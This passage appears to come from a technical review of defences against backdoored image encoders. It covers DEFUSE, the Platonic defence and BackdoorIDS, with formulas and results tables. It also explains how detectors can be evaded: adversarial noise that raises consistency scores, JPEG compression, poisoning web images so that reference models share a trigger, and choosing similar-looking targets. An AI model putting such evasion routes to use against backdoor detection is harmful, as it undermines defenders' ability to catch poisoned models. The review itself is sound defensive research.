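$$s(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\hat{x})}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(\hat{x})\rVert}, \qquad \hat{x} = G\big(f(x)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the fine-tuned generator and $\hat{x}$ is the redrawn picture. A low score means the picture and its representation don't match, and the default threshold is 0.1.

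Suppose DINOv2 gives a photograph of a dog the vector (0.9, 0.1). If the photograph is clean, the generator produces an image of another dog, which DINOv2 places at (0.8, 0.2), and the score is 0.99. If the photograph carries the trigger patch, the suspect encoder outputs a truck's vector and the generator produces an image of a truck. DINOv2 places the truck at (−0.1, 0.9) but still places the patched photograph near (0.9, 0.1), because DINOv2 doesn't have the backdoor. The score is then about 0, and DEFUSE flags the photograph.

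The choice of comparison matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues tried several on the same redrawn pictures, with these AUROC scores:

| How the two pictures are compared | CLIP Backdoor | CTRL | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel by pixel | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Through written captions | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Through DINOv2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

DINOv2, however, gives the highest scores to pictures with one clear object and the lowest to crowded scenes, ambiguous subjects and pictures full of text or symbols. Clean pictures of the low-scoring kinds are more likely to cause false alarms.

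### Results on seven attacks

The main comparison uses AUPRC, which summarises what share of triggered pictures a detector catches and what share of its alarms are correct, across all thresholds. Random guessing scores about 0.5 here, which suggests that about half of the test pictures carried a trigger.

| Attack | Triggered pictures DEFUSE caught | AUPRC: DEFUSE | AUPRC: DeDe | AUPRC: DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
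| Saha's patch | 85% | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| CTRL | 76% | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| BLTO | 87% | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| CLIP Backdoor | 98% | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| BadEncoder | 93% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| DRUPE | 80% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| BadCLIP | 92% | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The 0.81 for DRUPE supports the mismatch argument, since DRUPE is designed to make triggered vectors look like clean ones. The lead is smaller than it appears in the table, though, because a density-based detector that Chen and colleagues also tested scored 0.79. Some of DEFUSE's misses may also be harmless, because Saha's patch produced the target label only 51% of the time in this test, and a triggered picture that keeps its correct representation has no mismatch to detect.

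The generator was trained on ordinary photographs, but the method also worked on other kinds of images. The AUROC was 0.95 and 0.96 on two sets of aerial pictures, 0.98 on skin lesions, and 0.90 on chest X-rays, where the method flagged 17% of clean pictures.

### Why DECREE scores so badly

DECREE scores low in these tests because Feng and colleagues designed it to detect whether an encoder is backdoored, while the tests require a decision about each image.

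Hou and colleagues adapted DECREE to detect individual pictures that contain a trigger. They compared the patch DECREE recovered with the corresponding region of each picture and treated a close match as a sign of the trigger. DECREE correctly identified the encoders backdoored by BadEncoder and CLIP Backdoor, but the adapted version's AUROC for individual pictures was 0.36 and 0.35, below chance.

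This can happen because DECREE's search accepts any patch that makes the vectors match, whether or not it looks like the attacker's. A recovered patch can therefore prove that an encoder has a backdoor but still be useless for recognising the real trigger. Chen and colleagues presumably made a similar conversion. DEFUSE can't assess an encoder without triggered pictures.

### When one picture in a hundred carries the trigger

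In the BadEncoder test, DEFUSE flagged 93% of the triggered pictures, and 84% of the pictures it flagged were triggered. With equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, that means it also flagged about 17% of the clean ones. If triggered pictures were rare, false alarms would therefore far outnumber correct ones.

Chen and colleagues ran a test with 1% of the data poisoned, in which each defence could remove at most 10%. The results were much weaker:

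| Attack | Poisons DEFUSE found | ASR without defence | ASR with DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha's patch | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| BadEncoder | 39% | 84% | 88% |
| BadCLIP | 73% | 89% | 73% |
| CLIP Backdoor | 93% | 95% | 0% |

DEFUSE's ranking identifies poisons better than chance, since removing a random tenth of the data would remove only 10% of them on average. But for three of the four attacks, enough poisons remained to preserve most of the backdoor's effect.

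Chen and colleagues then added a step, training a classifier to recognise poisoned pictures using 10,000 clean ones. This found at least 99.8% of the poisons in all four cases, and the ASR fell to 0.1% or less. The same step raised the share of poisons found by an older filter, PatchSearch, from 23% to 98% on Saha's patch, so much of the improvement is due to the classifier. But the classifier only works well if the filter has already found a reasonable number of poisons. PatchSearch found few of the BadCLIP poisons, and the classifier raised its share to only 18%.

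### Repairing pictures and resisting an informed attacker

Chen and colleagues also use the generator to clean suspicious pictures instead of rejecting them. They add some noise to the picture, use the generator to remove it, and pass the result to the encoder. This reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 8% for CLIP Backdoor and from 89% to 0% for BadCLIP.

Most of the cleaned pictures still got the wrong label. Accuracy was 22% for CLIP Backdoor and 28% for BadCLIP, compared with 63% and 60% for the same encoders on pictures that never had a trigger. Cleaning removes the trigger's effect but also much of the information needed to label the picture correctly. Most users would do better to reject a flagged picture than to trust the cleaned version.

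To test DEFUSE against an attacker who knows about it, Chen and colleagues added faint noise to pictures, with the noise tuned to raise the consistency score. The AUROC dropped to 0.78. When the defender added random noise to these pictures, the AUROC rose to 0.90.

The test could understate or overstate DEFUSE's robustness. The attacker's objective includes only the consistency score, with nothing to keep the backdoor working. The easiest way to make a patched picture of a dog consistent may be to restore its representation to that of a dog, in which case DEFUSE would be right to let it pass. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the altered pictures still produced the target. They also didn't try an attacker who expects the defender's random noise. DEFUSE was more clearly robust to poisons in its own training data, where up to 30,000 malicious pictures, 3.3% of the total, had little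 effect.

### The Platonic defence learns which vectors belong together

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids redrawing anything. The method is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models trained separately come to organise the world in similar ways. The paper compares eight public models and finds that they mostly agree on which pictures are near neighbours. Untrained networks of the same designs showed almost no agreement, so the agreement comes from learning rather than architecture.

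The defence uses a suspect encoder, the source, and $K$ trusted references, by default DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. A network receives all their vectors for one picture and converts them into a common form, $h^s$ for the source and $h^{r_k}$ for each reference. It then computes an energy $E$, which is low when the vectors fit together:

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(h^s, h^{r_k}\big) + \beta$$

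The network learns the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along with the conversion. Suppose $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -5$. For an ordinary dog image, the source might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two references, which gives an energy of −3.5. For a patched dog image that the source places among trucks, similarities of 0.1 and 0 give an energy of 4.5.

Training needs neither labels nor triggered pictures. Matched examples combine all the encoders' vectors for one picture. Mismatched ones combine vectors from different pictures, such as the source's vector for a truck with the references' vectors for a dog. The network learns to tell the two apart by minimising

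$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(-E) - \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\big(1-\sigma(-E_m)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, $E$ is the energy of a matched example and $E_1$ to $E_M$ are those of $M$ mismatched ones. In the example, the matched dog gets a probability of 0.97 and the mismatched one 0.01.

### What the mutual-information bound says

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between the two kinds of example can't be small if the encoders share information. Write $s$ for the source's vector and $r$ for the references' vectors. An ideal energy would be

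$$E^*(s, r) = -\log p(s \mid r)$$

where $p(s \mid r)$ is how likely a clean source is to produce $s$ for a picture with reference vectors $r$. It measures how surprising the source's vector is to someone who already knows the references'.

For matched pairs, the average surprise is $H(S \mid R)$, the uncertainty about the source's vector that remains once the references are known. For mismatched pairs, the references describe a different picture and are no help. The average surprise is then at least $H(S)$, the uncertainty without any references, and usually higher because the references are misleading. Subtracting one from the other gives

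$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \;\ge\; H(S) - H(S \mid R) \;=\; I(S;R)$$

The quantity $I(S;R)$ is the mutual information, the amount that the references reveal about the source's vector.

To illustrate the bound, suppose that half of all pictures show dogs and half show trucks. The references always identify which one a picture shows, and the source's vector lands in the right region 90% of the time. A vector in the right region has a surprise of −log 0.9 = 0.105, and one in the wrong region has a surprise of −log 0.1 = 2.303. The average surprise is 0.325 for matched pairs. Randomly mismatched pairs agree half the time, so their average is 1.204. The gap is 0.879, well above the mutual information of 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If the source's vector were unrelated to the picture, both averages would be 0.693 and the gap would be zero.

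Individual scores vary, so a gap between averages doesn't by itself prevent errors. Chen and colleagues add that if the scores stay close to their averages, a threshold halfway between the averages limits each kind of error to at most $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the gap and $\kappa$ describes the spread. They measured gaps of about 3.2, so if $\kappa$ were 0.5, for example, the limit would be 0.6%.

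### Random mismatches are not backdoors

The proof concerns a source vector taken from a randomly chosen picture, but an attacker chooses one target and maps every triggered picture to it. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so two random pictures nearly always show different things, and we can learn little from the average about pairs with similar content. If the target is one breed of dog and the triggered picture shows another, the false vector may look quite plausible when compared with the reference models' vectors.

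There is also a technical difficulty. The loss above doesn't teach the network the ideal energy exactly. Apart from a constant, it teaches the ratio

$$-E \approx \log \frac{p(s \mid r)}{p(s)}$$

which compares how likely the source's vector is for this picture with how likely it is overall. Chen and colleagues note that the extra $p(s)$ cancels in the gap. It does so because mismatched pairs reuse ordinary vectors in a different order, so the source's vectors have the same distribution in both groups. The vectors of triggered pictures needn't follow that distribution.

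Suppose vectors in the trucks' region make up 1% of all vectors but only 0.01% of those for dogs. The ratio for a patched dog is then 0.01, which is clear evidence of a mismatch. But the backdoor may instead produce a vector unlike any clean one, as BadEncoder does when it makes some features unusually large. Such a vector might have a probability of one in a billion both for dogs and overall, so the ratio would be 1 and give no evidence of a mismatch. An outlier detector such as Beatrix would detect this vector more easily.

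The published results are consistent with this concern. For CLIP Backdoor and Noisy Alignment, the paper lists AUROC scores of 0.999 or more beside the measured gaps, but these scores apparently come from randomly mismatched pairs. For real triggered images from these attacks, it reports an AUROC of 0.95. Random mismatches are a useful substitute in training, but the guarantee doesn't extend to targets that an attacker chooses.

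### Detection and purification results

Chen and colleagues tested seven backdoors in the image encoder DINO and two in CLIP. The table gives the average AUROC for each group. Decomp is an earlier defence, and DetectCLIP looks for unusual densities among the vectors.

| Detector | Seven attacks on DINO | Two attacks on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic defence | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Decomp | 0.99 | 0.72 |
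| Beatrix | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| DeDe | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DetectCLIP | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The Platonic defence is the only detector that does well in both columns, though it isn't the best in either. A user who doesn't know the attack would probably value doing well in both. Beatrix's average of 0.97 is surprising because Tao and colleagues had found that it couldn't detect DRUPE, one of the seven attacks. To reach that average, Beatrix must have scored at least about 0.8 on DRUPE, even if it was perfect on the other six. Chen and colleagues planted the backdoors by briefly retraining a finished encoder, which may have left more obvious traces than the original method.

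The method's clearest advantage is that it can repair representations. A second version of the network learns to remove noise from the source's vectors, using the references as a guide. At test time, it produces a vector in the source's space that is consistent with the references, so a classifier already built on the suspect encoder can still be used.

On the seven DINO attacks, this raised average accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.6% to 66.5% and reduced the ASR from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence. For the CLIP attacks, the ASR fell to 0% and accuracy on triggered pictures reached 54.8%, about twice the accuracy on DEFUSE's repaired pictures with a smaller version of CLIP. Noisy Alignment, an attack by the same team, was the hardest to remove, and 18% of triggered pictures still produced the target.

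The references are valuable for repair because DeDe's error can indicate that a vector is wrong without identifying the right one. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues used DeDe's decoder to adjust a triggered picture's vector until the redrawn picture matched the input better. Strong adjustments stopped the attack, but the correct label appeared in at most 0.2% of cases in the BadEncoder test.

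### BackdoorIDS compares an encoder with itself

BackdoorIDS covers a picture tile by tile and looks for a jump in the suspect encoder's vector. It needs no second model, other pictures or training. Huang and colleagues set a separate limit for each picture on how far apart two vectors can be and still count as neighbours. They multiply the average distance between the first five vectors by a constant, 5 for small encoders and 50 for large ones. Suppose a trigger keeps the first five vectors within 0.001 of one another. With a constant of 5, the limit is at most 0.005, so a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two groups. For a clean picture whose early vectors differ by 0.02, the limit is 0.1, and vectors that change gradually stay in one group.

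BackdoorIDS worked on the larger systems where DeDe struggled. It caught 97% of BadVision's triggered pictures and between 93% and 96% of BadCLIP's, but the false alarm rate was again high, from 24% to 28%. Checking one picture took about 0.2 seconds with CLIP and 3.2 seconds with LLaVA-1.5, which already needs 9.9 seconds to process a picture.

Ordinary image compression can defeat BackdoorIDS. When Huang and colleagues saved BadCLIP's test images at a JPEG quality setting below 40, the method could no longer recognise the triggered ones. For BadEncoder, detection declined only at a setting of 20, where the compression had also disabled some of the triggers.

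### When the reference is wrong

DEFUSE and the Platonic defence can be only as trustworthy as their references. Chen and colleagues tested the Platonic defence with four references and corrupted some of them on purpose:

| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered pictures | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
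| All four | 0% | 100% |

Corrupting either of the other two references alone also left the ASR at 0%. The defence evidently depends heavily on SigLIP2, and the default version uses only SigLIP2 and DINOv2, the pair whose joint corruption nearly disabled it. More references would be safer, but only if an attacker can't corrupt several at once. Public encoders often learn from images collected from the internet, so someone who poisons widely used web images could plant the same trigger in the suspect and in a reference, making both give the same wrong answer.

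A user who has a trusted encoder, such as DINOv2, could build a new classifier on it and avoid the suspect encoder. Comparing the two makes more sense for someone whose existing software depends on the suspect encoder's vectors, or who needs an ability that the trusted encoder lacks.

### When the target resembles the picture

A mismatch is easy to find when the encoder gives a photograph of a dog the representation of a banana, but it would be much harder to find if the attacker wanted one traffic sign to pass for another. To detect the swap, DINOv2 would have to separate the two signs clearly, and DEFUSE's generator would have to draw the right one from the suspect vector. Chen and colleagues report averages over many kinds of picture, which don't show how detection changes as the target becomes more similar to the input.

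The Platonic defence's results on adversarial attacks suggest that subtler changes are harder to detect. These attacks alter a picture slightly to make an encoder's classifier mislabel it, without aiming for a particular label, so the false representation may be close to the true one. The defence detected them with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.94 for the DINO backdoors. The comparison isn't exact, since the alterations may also affect the references.

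A change of style poses a similar problem. A backdoor that makes a picture count as black and white may leave the main object untouched, and DINOv2 could produce nearly the same representation for both versions. Both defences work on pictures, so Chen and colleagues did not test triggers in text prompts.

### An untried test for BadRSSD

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of DEFUSE, the Platonic defence, BackdoorIDS or DeDe on BadRSSD. Wang and colleagues first described BadRSSD in March 2026, before DEFUSE and the Platonic defence appeared, but the later tests used only attacks on encoders. To apply these methods to RSSD, a defender would first have to choose which of its inner layers to use as the representation.

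RSSD already redraws its input, so a simpler comparison may be enough. A defender could pass the patched photograph and RSSD's output through DINOv2 and compute DEFUSE's score without training a generator. If RSSD returns a cartoon girl instead of the face, the score should drop whether the weights or the accompanying program caused the substitution.
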